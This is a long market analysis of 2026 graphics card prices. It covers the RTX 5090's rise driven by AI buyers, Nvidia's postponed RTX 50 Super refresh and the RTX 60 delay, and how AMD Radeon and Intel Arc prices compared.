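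Memory speed matters as well as capacity. According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB of memory per second, nearly twice as much as the RTX 5080. If a 15 GB model uses all its parameters for each word or piece of a word, the card has to read all 15 GB each time, so it can produce at most about 120 of these pieces a second.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the computer must also store a correction for each parameter and a record of earlier corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so an RTX 5090 can fully train a model of slightly under two billion parameters. People who adapt larger models on a desktop usually leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model.

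A company or researcher could rent a faster GPU in a data centre, but owning a card keeps private data on the premises and avoids hourly fees. At $4,900, the card may be a reasonable investment for a business if it saves money, but for a gamer it is only an expense. This is the main reason to expect AI users to outbid gamers when cards are scarce.

### Nvidia's workstation cards

Nvidia also sells cards for professional desktop computers under the name RTX Pro. They cost more than GeForce cards with similar chips but usually have more memory and drivers certified for professional software. If the RTX 5090 is now effectively a workstation card, these are its closest competitors.

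The RTX Pro 4500, a workstation card, also has 32 GB of memory. In July it generally cost around $3,100, according to TechSpot, $880 less than the cheapest RTX 5090. That is about $97 per gigabyte, compared with $124 for the RTX 5090. The RTX Pro 4500 was the better buy for someone who needed only the 32 GB.

The RTX Pro 4500's GPU is closer to an RTX 5080's, though, and the card reads its memory at about half the speed of an RTX 5090. Buyers were evidently paying extra for speed, which weakens the claim that 32 GB of memory alone accounts for the RTX 5090's price. This doesn't show whether the buyers were gamers or AI users, since a faster GPU is just as useful to both.

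The RTX Pro 6000 is the more revealing comparison because it uses the same GB202 chip as the RTX 5090, with 96 GB of memory. Wccftech (2026) reported that its price had risen by more than 50%, to $13,250. Three RTX 5090s at August's price would have cost $14,700 for the same total memory, and the buyer would have had to split a large AI model across them.

The RTX Pro 6000's price puts a rough ceiling on what an AI buyer should pay for the gaming card. At October's price of $9,400, an RTX 5090 cost about 70% as much as an RTX Pro 6000 at $13,250, for a third of the memory. Unless the Pro 6000's price had also risen a lot by then, AI buyers had little reason to choose the 5090 if they could find and afford the larger card. This may partly explain why RTX 5090 prices fell in November.

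Nvidia has a clear incentive to put the GB202 chip in workstation cards. Before its price rise, the RTX Pro 6000 must have cost a little under $8,800, or about $90 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $62 for the RTX 5090 at MSRP. According to Gigabyte's chief executive, Nvidia favours the cards that earn more per gigabyte, which would put the workstation card first. The workstation card also brings in over four times as much per chip. The RTX 5090's high shop price weakens this incentive only to the extent that Nvidia receives the extra money, and much of it may go to resellers.

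### Whether it is still a gaming card

TechSpot has become steadily more certain that the RTX 5090 isn't a gaming card. In February it wrote that the card worked far more like a product for AI professionals. In July it called the 5090 a workstation card for AI, with prices to match, and in August it said the card "isn't really a gaming GPU anymore".

This goes too far as a description of the product. The RTX 5090 is still the fastest card for games, and it uses the same GeForce software as Nvidia's other gaming cards. But TechSpot's argument is mainly about price and buyers, and it is hard to dispute on price, because very few people will spend $4,900 on a graphics card for entertainment.

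The best evidence about who was buying the RTX 5090 is its price between April and July. Gamers had largely stopped buying at the higher prices, and the average price of other cards was flat, but the RTX 5090 rose by 12%, and by as much as 20% in the Netherlands. If its buyers had been ordinary gamers, its price would probably have stalled like that of the RTX 5080, which was already selling poorly at much lower prices.

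Gaming performance also doesn't explain why the price gap between the two cards grew. The RTX 5090 cost twice as much as the RTX 5080 at MSRP and more than three times as much in July, but its speed advantage in games had not increased.

A sharper cut in RTX 5090 supply could have had the same effects if some wealthy enthusiasts were willing to pay almost anything for the fastest card. AI demand is the more likely explanation because AI buyers have a practical reason to keep paying as the price rises. But the two causes work together, and price data can't separate their effects.

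Gamers who were willing to buy a new PC could get an RTX 5090 for less than the prices in the surveys. In January, TechRadar found that a whole PC with the card didn't cost much more than the card alone, and suggested that buying the PC and selling its other parts might be the cheapest way to get one. By summer, the card alone started at $4,800, more than some complete PCs that included it, according to Windows Central's *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800*. The PC makers had probably bought their cards earlier or at better prices.

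Only sales records could show directly who buys the RTX 5090, and neither TechSpot nor Tom's Hardware breaks sales down by type of buyer. The monthly hardware survey from Steam, the largest shop for PC games, can show whether gamers own the card, but it doesn't count cards in office workstations, and some people use the same card for both games and AI. Bulk exports to AI companies, or conversions of the card for use in servers, would be stronger evidence of AI demand because gamers have no use for either.

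US export rules show that the RTX 5090 is powerful enough to matter for AI. When the card launched in 2025, the United States restricted its sale in China, so Nvidia made a version with reduced AI performance, the RTX 5090 D, for that market. These rules do not show who was buying the card in 2026.

AI users could also set the price without buying most of the cards. When supply is short, the price depends on what the last few buyers are willing to pay. If a shop has ten cards for four AI users who would each pay $5,000 and eight gamers with different limits, the price rises until two gamers give up. The AI users still buy only four of the ten cards.

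### Reports that production had ended

In October, the shortage led to rumours that Nvidia had stopped making the card. On 10 October, Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* that Nvidia was said to be reserving the GB202 chip for workstation cards, and that RTX 5090 prices had passed $8,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* reported that Nvidia was switching to data centre GPUs as well as professional ones.

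Nvidia could switch from the RTX 5090 to RTX Pro cards almost immediately, because it can put a finished GB202 chip on either. Its data centre GPUs are different chips, so making more of them would take TSMC capacity from the GB202, and shops would notice only months later.

Around the time of the rumour, on 12 October, TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* reported that an American PC maker expected much higher retail prices for graphics cards in general. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* reported that several retailers had removed their RTX 5090 listings and that the card was missing from Nvidia's own shop. By then the card cost $8,500 on Amazon.

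Nvidia did not answer requests for comment from Tom's Hardware and other sites, but Jeff Fisher, the senior vice president in charge of GeForce, spoke to Taiwanese media after an RTX Spark launch event in Taipei. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) quotes a translation in which Fisher said the card "has certainly not been discontinued" and that Nvidia would keep shipping it. He also called the supply chain and production capacity "somewhat constrained".

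Fisher's remark settles whether Nvidia has officially ended the product, as far as a translated remark can. Lilly thought it settled the whole matter, but Fisher gave no volumes, so actual supply is as uncertain as it was after January's replies about the RTX 5070 Ti.

Later reports suggested that supply was worse than "somewhat constrained". On 27 October, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 stock is looking shakier by the day* reported that board partners were struggling to get components for the desktop card, and concluded that Nvidia had effectively sidelined it without discontinuing it. It also reported that XMG was raising prices for RTX 5090 laptops because of "substantial price increases for upcoming GPU shipments". The laptop price increases are weaker evidence about the desktop card, because the laptop version has a smaller chip, the GB203, and 24 GB of memory.

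Nvidia probably kept producing the RTX 5090 but supplied so few that many shops could not keep it in stock. The accounts don't show whether Nvidia made fewer GB202 chips or put more of them in workstation cards. If it put more in workstation cards, AI customers directly took supply from gamers, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed this or published figures that could rule it out.

Going into December, the card was officially still in production, and its price had fallen from October's peak in both the United States and Germany. Schilling, in *GeForce RTX 5090*, asked how much further the price would drop. But American buyers were still paying a third more than in August and more than three times the MSRP.

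### Whether the card flatters Nvidia's gaming revenue

In February, TechSpot added that selling the RTX 5090 as a GeForce card was convenient for Nvidia because it raised the gaming division's revenue. Nvidia reported gaming and workstation sales separately until May 2026, so an AI company's purchase of an RTX 5090 counted as gaming revenue, while its purchase of an RTX Pro 4500 counted as workstation revenue. RTX 5090 sales to AI companies would therefore make the gaming division look healthier than gamers' own spending justified.

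That is very likely true to some extent, but TechSpot gave no figures. Testing it properly would require knowing how many RTX 5090s were sold, how much Nvidia received for each and what share went to AI users, none of which Nvidia publishes.

If Nvidia received $1,500 for each RTX 5090, 100,000 cards sold to AI users would have brought in $150 million, just under 1% of its $16.0 billion in gaming revenue for fiscal 2026. AI users would have had to buy more than a million cards to account for a tenth of that revenue. The $1,500 is an assumption, but Nvidia is unlikely to have received several times more per card, because fiscal 2026 ended in January 2026, before most of the card's price increase.

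Higher shop prices can't fill the gap, because Nvidia gets none of the increase when a reseller charges $9,400 for a card that left Nvidia's supply chain months earlier. Nvidia would benefit from a price increase only if it charged more for the GPU and memory bundle.

Nvidia now reports gaming and workstation sales together under Edge Computing, so counting the RTX 5090 as a gaming card or a workstation card doesn't change the total. There is no longer a separate gaming figure that the card's sales could inflate.

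## The RTX 50 Super cards that did not arrive

Besides making fewer RTX 50 cards, Nvidia reportedly held back improved versions, the RTX 50 Super series. Nvidia has never announced these cards. Their names, specifications and release dates come from leaks, and their prices are guesses.

According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia won't release new gaming GPU for 'first year in three decades'* (2026), The Information's sources said Nvidia had finished designing a refresh code-named "Kicker" before postponing it indefinitely. Tom's Guide took Kicker to be the Super series.

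### The expected cards

The FPS Review traced the specifications to Kopite, a leaker who posts as kopite7kimi. It says Kopite has an excellent track record on Nvidia GPU specifications, but treats Kopite's release schedules as informed speculation. The specifications below are from Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028*, and the expected prices are from Tom's Guide. Brackets show the change from the existing card.

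| Rumoured card | Memory | Cores | Power | Expected price | MSRP of the existing card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Super | 18 GB (+6) | 6,400 (+256) | 275 W (+25) | $549–599 | $549 |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super | 24 GB (+8) | 8,960 (+0) | 350 W (+50) | $749–799 | $749 |
| RTX 5080 Super | 24 GB (+8) | 10,752 (+0) | 415 W (+55) | $999–1,199 | $999 |

The extra memory would come from replacing each 2 GB GDDR7 chip with a 3 GB chip. Each chip has its own 32-bit connection to the GPU, and the RTX 5080 has eight chips. Nvidia could therefore increase the card's memory from 16 GB to 24 GB without redesigning the GPU.

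The upgrade would have been almost entirely in memory. The RTX 5070 Super would have had 4% more cores, the units that do the GPU's calculations, and the other two cards would have had the same number as before. PC Gamer doubted that a refresh with only higher clock speeds would sell well, because the RTX 50 cards it had tested were easy to overclock, so owners could raise the speed themselves.

Later leaks added two cheaper models: an RTX 5060 Super with 12 GB of memory, according to Notebookcheck, and an RTX 5050 with 9 GB. Lilly (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock* that the power supply maker Seasonic also listed three Super cards in its online calculator. That is weak evidence, since Seasonic could have copied the names from the same leaks.

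### What the RTX 40 Super cards did for buyers

Graphics card makers typically release a refresh 12 to 18 months after a new generation, according to the games site PCGamesN. Nvidia's last refresh followed this pattern. It unveiled three RTX 40 Super cards in January 2024 at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas. The last of the three, the RTX 4080 Super, was released on 31 January, according to TechPowerUp.

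| New card | Price and memory | Card it replaced | Launch price and memory | What Nvidia did with the old card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Super | $599, 12 GB | RTX 4070 | $599, 12 GB | Cut its price to $549 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | $799, 16 GB | RTX 4070 Ti | $799, 12 GB | Stopped making it |
| RTX 4080 Super | $999, 16 GB | RTX 4080 | $1,199, 16 GB | Stopped making it |

The RTX 4070 Super had about a fifth more cores than the RTX 4070 for the same price. The RTX 4070 Ti Super had a third more memory than the RTX 4070 Ti. The RTX 4080 Super was only slightly faster than the RTX 4080 but cost $200 less.

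Buyers of the older cards could also benefit. The RTX 4070 remained available for $50 less, and a shop with a leftover RTX 4080 would have struggled to sell it for $1,199 when a slightly faster card cost $999. But Nvidia stopped making two of the three older cards, so any discounts on those lasted only until stock ran out.

### What buyers lost in 2026

At the expected prices, the RTX 50 Super cards would have improved memory much more than the RTX 40 Super cards did. The RTX 5070 Ti costs $47 per gigabyte of memory at MSRP, and a Super version at $749 to $799 would have cost $31 to $33. The RTX 5070 would have gone from $46 to between $31 and $33, and the RTX 5080 from $62 to between $42 and $50.

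Gamers would probably have gained most from the RTX 5070 Super, because the existing RTX 5070 has 12 GB of memory, the least of the three existing cards. PCGamesN considered 16 GB largely enough for games and 24 GB useful for future games and for running AI models at home.

The lost discounts on older models are harder to estimate. Nvidia cut the price of the RTX 4070 by 8% in 2024, and the same cut would have brought the RTX 5070 down to about $500. But shops were already selling it for $480 in November 2025. A refresh might have lowered that price further or delayed its rise, but the 2024 cut gives no reason to expect a large drop.

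Buyers would have needed both the Super launch and 2025 memory prices to get the expected prices in the table. By February, the ordinary RTX 5070 Ti cost $1,000 in the United States, so a version with 8 GB more memory would hardly have sold for $749.

### Why Super cards might have been dear or rare

A 3 GB chip reportedly cost $60 to $70 in July, about three times as much as a 2 GB chip. TweakTown, citing sources of the hardware news site VideoCardz, put the price of the 2 GB chip at around $20. Using the larger chips would therefore have added $320 to $400 to the cost of a card with eight chips, and $240 to $300 to the cost of an RTX 5070 Super, which uses six.

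The table below adds these amounts to July's lowest US prices. The last column assumes that Nvidia would have added the 60% margin in TechSpot's model, which multiplies each extra dollar of memory cost by 2.5. Neither estimate includes markups by board partners or shops.

| Card | Ordinary version, July 2026 | Super version, extra memory at cost | Super version, with Nvidia's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
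| RTX 5070 | $600 ($50 per GB) | $840–900 ($47–50 per GB) | $1,200–1,350 ($67–75 per GB) |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $960 ($60 per GB) | $1,280–1,360 ($53–57 per GB) | $1,760–1,960 ($73–82 per GB) |
| RTX 5080 | $1,250 ($78 per GB) | $1,570–1,650 ($65–69 per GB) | $2,050–2,250 ($85–94 per GB) |

If Nvidia had raised prices only enough to cover the extra cost, the Super cards would have offered slightly more memory per dollar than the ordinary ones, but if it had added its usual margin, they would have offered less. By summer, the refresh had therefore probably lost its main attraction, although some people would still have paid for 24 GB because no other GeForce card below the RTX 5090 had that much.

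The $20 price for a 2 GB chip also helps explain the mainstream cards' prices in August. It equals $10 per gigabyte, a little over three times the normal price, which is about the increase that would produce those card prices in TechSpot's model. If VideoCardz's sources are right, Nvidia was paying far less per gigabyte for the memory in its existing cards than it would have paid for the 3 GB chips.

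Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* argued that Nvidia had no good price for the cards. It could let them sell for far more than it had planned, or hold board partners to a price at which they would lose money and so make no cards. The second outcome assumes that partners buy their own memory. Tom's Hardware wrote that they had done so since late 2025, which conflicts with January's reports that Nvidia was still supplying it. If those reports were right, Nvidia could have prevented its partners' losses by charging less for the bundled GPU and memory and earning less itself.

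Nvidia also had a more profitable use for the chips. According to Club386, the RTX Pro 6000 workstation card contains the same 3 GB chips. Its 96 GB of memory uses 32 of them, enough for four RTX 5080 Supers. At the top of the expected price range, those four cards together would have sold for less than $4,800, while one RTX Pro 6000 cost $13,250 after its price rise.

Even among gaming cards, the Super versions would have ranked low for revenue per gigabyte of memory, the measure that Gigabyte's chief executive said Nvidia uses to decide what to make. At $749, the RTX 5070 Ti Super would have brought in $31 per gigabyte, not much more than the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti.

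Launching the Super cards could also have reduced the supply of existing models. Two 24 GB cards need as much memory as three 16 GB cards, and the RTX 5080 Super and RTX 5070 Ti Super would have used the same GB203 GPU as the standard versions. But the Super cards might have increased the total number of cards by using 3 GB memory chips, as the 12 GB laptop GPU does, if memory makers could supply more of these chips without making fewer 2 GB ones.

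AI users would have been interested too, because 24 GB is enough for some language models that don't fit on a 16 GB card. At $1,199 or less, a 24 GB card would have been much cheaper than an RTX 5090, which cost $3,500 in February. It might have drawn some AI users away from the RTX 5090, but they would then have competed with gamers for the Super cards.

### A release date that kept moving

The first rumours had Nvidia announcing the cards at CES in January 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 SUPER Hub*, which collects the site's stories on the subject, shows how the date moved:

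- On 10 November 2025, Nvidia had reportedly told board partners that it was postponing the cards until the third quarter of 2026 and had not cancelled them.
- On 13 January 2026, after a CES without new GeForce cards, the delay had become indefinite. TechSpot traced this report to Board Channels.
- On 9 June, the latest rumour was a release in early 2027, with the RTX 5060 Super added to the range.

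The Information's report of 5 February fits the second of these. But within days, according to Notebookcheck, there was another report that at least one Super card would come out in the third quarter of 2026. Notebookcheck thought readers had good reason to be sceptical of any new date.

In July, VideoCardz reported, based on a single anonymous source, that one board partner already had Super cards but that Nvidia would not release them because of the price of 3 GB chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners* took this as a sign that the cards were past the prototype stage.

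In October, the rumours narrowed to one card, a 24 GB RTX 5080. MEGAsizeGPU claimed that Nvidia would offer it to high-end gamers while moving the RTX 5090's chip to workstation cards (Silva, *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*). On 30 October, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas* (Lilly, 2026) cited reports that Nvidia was bringing the launch forward to around CES 2027 as stocks of the 16 GB version ran out.

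That plan seemed to collapse within two weeks. On 2 November, Lilly reported that board partners had not received the design materials or test kits needed to develop their own versions. The next day, TechRadar reported in *The 'probability is extremely high'* that Benchlife expected a delay. By 11 November, Nvidia had reportedly dropped the card because of the cost of GDDR7 and gone back to the 16 GB model, according to Lilly's *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (2026).

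The reports of missing design materials in November and finished cards in July are hard to reconcile. The 24 GB RTX 5080 may have been a new design, or one of the reports may have been wrong. The cancellation is also uncertain. The evidence for it is another Board Channels post, which said, in a translation quoted in TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'*, that Nvidia had given Chinese card makers no "clear subsequent launch schedule". TechRadar read this as a cancellation, but January's indefinite delay had sounded similar, and new dates followed it.

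If the October reports were accurate, the planned refresh may have made the ordinary RTX 5080 scarcer. Nvidia would have been letting stocks of the 16 GB version run down just as its lowest US price reached about $2,200. In 2024, buyers could choose the new card when the old one went out of production, but no replacement was available in autumn 2026.

### Whether to wait for the RTX 60

Summaries of The Information's report disagree about when mass production of the RTX 60 series will start. Tom's Guide wrote that Nvidia had moved it to the end of 2027. PC Gamer and The FPS Review wrote that the end of 2027 was the original target and that Nvidia would now miss it. TrendForce's summary agrees with them, so their reading is more likely. Production would then start in 2028, and cards would reach shops some months later.

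The RTX 50 series came out in January 2025, so launching its successor in 2028 would mean a gap of at least three years. The previous two gaps were just over two years. Nvidia has not announced a date, and leakers still disagree on the year.

People who waited for the Super cards in 2026 mostly ended up paying more. The cheapest RTX 5070 cost $480 in November 2025 and $799 a year later, an increase of $319. But those who gave up waiting in July could buy an RTX 5070 Ti for slightly less than in February.

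In February, Tom's Guide advised people building a PC to stop waiting and buy what they could find, while PC Gamer suggested that owners of a reasonably powerful card might want to keep it. Both suggestions still make sense, because waiting is much easier for someone who can already play the games they want.

The longer gap between generations makes buying a card at the end of 2026 less risky in one respect. On Nvidia's old schedule, a new generation would have been due to replace an RTX 50 card within months of a December purchase. Now the card will probably remain part of Nvidia's newest generation for at least another year. Over 18 months, a $799 RTX 5070 costs about $44 a month, not counting any resale value.

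Waiting for the RTX 60 also doesn't guarantee a lower price. PC Gamer thought Nvidia might be counting on the memory shortage to end by 2028. But SK Hynix has since said 2027 will be the "worst year" and the shortage will last until 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. If that forecast is right, the RTX 60 cards will go on sale while memory is still scarce. A buyer without a usable card would have to wait more than a year for them, unless AMD or Intel releases something suitable first.

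## AMD and Intel: cheaper cards, then rising prices

AMD, which makes Radeon cards, and Intel, which makes Arc cards, are Nvidia's only sizeable rivals in gaming graphics. Both had a chance to win customers while Nvidia was launching no new gaming cards and reportedly making fewer cards. For much of 2026, some Radeon cards were much better value than their GeForce equivalents. But Radeon prices rose too, Arc cards became hard to find, and neither company took much of the market from Nvidia.

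### Which Radeon cards held their prices

AMD's current range, the RX 9000 series, came out in 2025. Its fastest card, the RX 9070 XT, competes with the RTX 5070 Ti and also has 16 GB of memory.

| Lowest in-stock US price | RX 9060 XT 8 GB | RX 9060 XT 16 GB | RX 9070 | RX 9070 XT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP | $299 | $349 | $549 | $599 |
| November 2025 | $275 | $350 | $540 | $580 |
| February 2026 | $330 | $400 | $570 | $700 |
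| April 2026 | $350 | $440 | $610 | $710 |
| July 2026 | $360 | $450 | $620 | $690 |
| August 2026 | $360 | $460 | $630 | $750 |
| Average change in ten countries, November to August | +34% | +27% | +12% | +16% |

(Prices are from TechSpot's surveys. The last row averages the changes in local prices.)

Prices for the RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT rose much less than prices for Nvidia's 16 GB cards. In July, they averaged 4% and 8% above true MSRP, compared with about 20% for the Nvidia cards, according to TechSpot. The RX 9070 XT's price was more stable elsewhere than the American prices in the table suggest. Between November and February, it rose 21% in the United States but only 7% on average, and it fell 9% in Brazil, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

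The cheaper RX 9060 XT did not hold its price nearly as well. In July, the 16 GB version cost 18% more than true MSRP, about the same markup as on Nvidia's 16 GB cards. The price of the 8 GB version rose 34% between November and August, compared with 25% for Nvidia's 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti.

In July the 8 GB versions of Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti and AMD's RX 9060 XT cost the same in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, although the AMD card's MSRP is 21% lower. TechSpot had found their performance very similar and advised choosing the Nvidia card at equal prices because it has better features. Buyers of 8 GB cards therefore had little reason to choose AMD until August, when the RTX 5060 Ti jumped to $500 in the United States and the RX 9060 XT stayed at $360.

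AMD's advantage was greatest against the RTX 5070 Ti. At MSRP, that card costs 25% more than the RX 9070 XT. In November 2025 it cost 21% more on average across the ten countries. TechSpot put the difference at 42% in July and 50% in August.

But its price lists show that the difference had already reached about 42% in February, so most of it developed during the winter, when the RTX 5070 Ti was scarce and its price rose by 25%. That increase contributed more to AMD's best-known bargain than any change in the price of AMD's own card.

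The RX 9070 and the RTX 5070 are a fairer comparison, because both have an MSRP of $549 and the first price rise had little effect on the RTX 5070. They cost about the same in July. A month later the RTX 5070 cost about 15% more on average and $170 more in the United States.

By then, TechSpot thought Radeon was "clearly the way to go" for anyone who had to buy a card. In the United States, an RX 9070 XT cost only $20 more than a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, a much slower card. The RX 9070 was slightly better value than the RX 9070 XT, which cost 16% more but had been only 12% faster in TechSpot's tests of 52 games.

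Bendle found similar American prices in August, with the RX 9070 XT at $719 and the RX 9070 at $639. Even the RX 9070, whose price was among the most stable on the market, cost $145 more than the all-time low of $494 that Bendle lists for it.

### Why the RX 9070 cards rose so little

TechSpot said Radeon prices had risen less than GeForce prices because AMD uses GDDR6 memory instead of GDDR7 and has different profit margins. An earlier TechSpot survey found no sign that AMD had cut supply as sharply as Nvidia, which may be another reason.

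The type of memory matters only if GDDR7's price rose more than GDDR6's, because the two cost nearly the same before the shortage. GDDR6 clearly did get more expensive. TechSpot pointed to Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console with 16 GB of GDDR6, whose price had risen by $150 since mid-2025. It thought a decent part of that increase came from the memory. In July, it had described AMD and Nvidia as equally affected by rising graphics memory costs.

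Card prices in August still support the GDDR6 explanation. In the US, markups per gigabyte on AMD's four main cards and Intel's Arc B580 were close to the markup on Nvidia's RTX 5050, which also uses GDDR6, and well below those on Nvidia's GDDR7 cards. The RTX 5050 is the most useful example because AMD's pricing policy can't explain the price of an Nvidia card. But it is a slow card that few people want, and its US price jumped in October although its memory type hadn't changed.

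AMD's margins are harder to check. In TechSpot's model, an extra dollar of memory adds $2.50 to the price of the bundle at Nvidia's 60% margin. If AMD's margin were 40%, it would add only $1.67.

If the price of GDDR6 tripled from $2.50 to $7.50 per gigabyte, the memory on a 16 GB card would cost $80 more. That would add about $133 to the price of the bundle at a 40% margin and $200 at 60%. The 40% is an assumption, since AMD doesn't publish its margin on graphics cards. In August, the actual American markups on AMD's three 16 GB cards ranged from $81 to $151. Either a lower margin or a smaller rise in the price of GDDR6 would fit those markups.

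Supply best explains the difference that opened in winter. Retailers could hardly get the RTX 5070 Ti, and there were no comparable reports about the RX 9070 XT. Supply explains less of what happened in August, when retailers could order GeForce cards again but had to pay more for them.

Slow sales may also have kept some Radeon prices down. TechSpot thought this was why the two versions of the RX 9060 XT rose in price at different times. The 16 GB version is more popular, so shops kept restocking it with cards that had cost them more, and its price crept up all year. The 8 GB version sold more slowly, and its price then rose by an average of 16% in August. If the RX 9070 also sold slowly, old stock would partly explain its steady price.

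AI users probably also affected prices. They helped push up the price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti but have less interest in Radeon cards, because most AI software works best on Nvidia cards.

### AMD's new cards

Unlike Nvidia, AMD released new desktop gaming cards in 2026. The first, the RX 9070 GRE, came out between TechSpot's April and July surveys with an MSRP of $550, almost the same as the RX 9070's.

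TechSpot called this price bizarre because the GRE is 17% slower than the RX 9070. By July, shops were selling the GRE for an average of 6% less than the RX 9070, so it offered about 12% less performance for the money. The RX 9070 cost $620 in the United States, so the GRE would have needed to cost about $515 there to match its value. The GRE was cheap enough only in the Philippines. TechSpot told readers they could safely avoid it.

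AMD's other new card, the RX 9050, is an entry-level model. In August, TechSpot called it "diabolically bad" and noted that Intel's Arc B570 cost less. In the United States, the B570 was then $260, and an Arc B580 with 12 GB of memory cost less than $50 more than the RX 9050.

The American price of the RX 9070 rose from $610 in April to $620 in July, after the GRE had launched at $550. In a normal year, a new card at that price should have forced shops to discount the older one. While memory was expensive, a new model did not by itself bring prices down, which gives some idea of what buyers lost when Nvidia held back its Super cards. One badly priced card is a weak test, though, and better-value Super cards could have had a larger effect.

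### How the advantage narrowed

Reports of AMD price increases began before the pause became public. TweakTown's *AMD and NVIDIA graphics cards will be more expensive in early 2026* reported that AMD was expected to raise prices in January and Nvidia in February, as their fixed-price memory contracts ended. AMD may therefore have raised prices first, but Radeon prices still rose less than GeForce prices over the winter.

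The next report of an increase came on 1 July, when Khan (2026), in *AMD Tells ASUS, XFX, And Sapphire To Brace For 10% Costlier Radeon*, wrote that AMD had told board partners they would pay 10% more for bundles of GPUs and memory. The report came from Board Channels, which was also the source of several claims about Nvidia's production. Westphal (2026), in *AMD Radeon*, expected customers to notice the increase from autumn, because shops would first sell cards that board partners had already made.

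Shops raised prices faster than that, and by TechSpot's August survey, Radeon prices had risen by 11% on average. The bundle is only part of what a card costs, so a 10% increase in the bundle's price should have raised shop prices by less than 10%. Either other costs had risen too, or sellers were taking a little more profit. On 1 August, *AMD Finally Caves To Memory Shortage With GPU Price Hikes* (Killian, 2026) was already reporting another rumour from China that AMD's affordable cards would soon cost more.

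In September, Schilling's *Über alle Produktgruppen hinweg* reported talk of a further 10% price increase, this time on everything AMD sells. TechRadar's *AMD may be planning a 'price adjustment' of its GPUs and CPUs* attributed the same figure to industry insiders. If AMD made both 10% increases in full, board partners were paying 21% more than in June.

More detailed reports appeared in October. The German forum post *AMD soll Radeon-Preise für das vierte Quartal anheben* (SecurityDog, 2026) summarised AMD's reported increases to its recommended prices in China for the fourth quarter. It also gave German shop price ranges collected by the magazine PC Games Hardware. The table compares the lower end of those ranges with TechSpot's lowest German prices in August.

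| Card | Reported increase in China | Germany, August | Germany, mid-October | Change in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9060 XT 8 GB | 300 yuan | €370 | – | – |
| RX 9060 XT 16 GB | 600 yuan | €435 | €546 | +26% |
| RX 9070 GRE | 400 yuan | – | €580 | – |
| RX 9070 | 700 yuan | €630 | €670 | +6% |
| RX 9070 XT | none | €730 | €816 | +12% |

The increase on the 16 GB RX 9060 XT is exactly twice that on the 8 GB version, as expected if AMD was passing on the cost of memory. The RX 9070 XT doesn't fit that pattern, because it also has 16 GB but its recommended price did not change. Olšan remarked in *Grafické karty Radeon co nevidět zdraží, AMD globálně zvedlo ceny* that, paradoxically, this would probably make the most expensive card in the range the best value.

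AMD has not confirmed any worldwide increase, and German shops don't have to follow its recommended prices. The RX 9070 XT, for example, had become 12% more expensive in Germany since August even though AMD had reportedly left it out of the increase. The German figures are only roughly comparable because they come from two different price surveys.

TechSpot's October survey confirmed the trend, finding that Radeon prices were rising faster and catching up with GeForce prices. Prices had risen less for the RX 9070 series than for the cheaper Radeon cards. German prices followed the same pattern, with by far the largest increase on the 16 GB RX 9060 XT. At €546, it cost about 54% more than its true MSRP, converted at the exchange rate TechSpot had used in April. The RX 9070 cost about 20% more than its MSRP.

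By the end of October, AMD had therefore lost much of its advantage among cheaper cards, although TechSpot still considered the overall difference in value huge. Nvidia's prices had risen so much that AMD's could rise considerably and still be lower. Funk was already advising readers to buy before AMD's next price increase.

### Intel's Arc cards

Intel began selling Arc graphics cards in 2022. Its current generation, Battlemage, includes two gaming cards, the Arc B570 with an MSRP of $219 and the faster Arc B580 at $249. TechSpot found the B580 excellent value when it came out, partly because it had 12 GB of memory while Nvidia and AMD were still selling budget cards with 8 GB.

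| | Arc B570, US price | Countries with a price | Arc B580, US price | Countries with a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $260 | 10 | $290 | 10 |
| July 2026 | $230 | 8 | $310 | 8 |
| August 2026 | $260 | 7 | $310 | 8 |

The prices of Intel's B570 and B580 rose by only about 5% on average between April and July. In August the B570 rose by another 12% and the B580 by 7%, compared with 19% for GeForce cards. In the United States, the price of the B580 didn't change that month, while the RTX 5060 went from $340 to $450. The B580 had cost almost as much as the RTX 5060 in July, but in August it was $140 cheaper.

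Intel's low-priced Arc cards became harder to find. TechSpot found both models in all ten countries in April, but by August it found no price for either in India or the Philippines, or for the B570 in Australia. Where the B570 was still on sale, there were often only one or two offers. Its average price therefore covers a shrinking group of countries and shops, and is less reliable than the averages for Radeon and GeForce cards. TechSpot reported that Arc prices were still rising in October.

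Intel released no new gaming card for desktop PCs in the first half of 2026. It had long been rumoured to be planning a larger Battlemage card, the Arc B770, with 16 GB of memory and 32 Xe cores, compared with 20 in the B580. PC Gamer's *Intel's Arc B770 gaming graphics card claimed to be dead* covered a report by the website XDA that Intel had dropped the card because it was no longer financially viable. XDA cited the cost of memory and the money Intel would have had to spend on testing, marketing, distribution and driver updates.

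Intel has not confirmed this. At the Computex trade show in Taipei in June, the Dutch site Tweakers asked Alex Katouzian, who runs Intel's PC business, about the future of Arc desktop cards. TechSpot (2026) reported that he called GPUs a "super important" part of the company's PC range. Tweakers had heard from sources a year earlier that the B770 would come out at the end of 2025, but it now believed Intel had probably cancelled the card.

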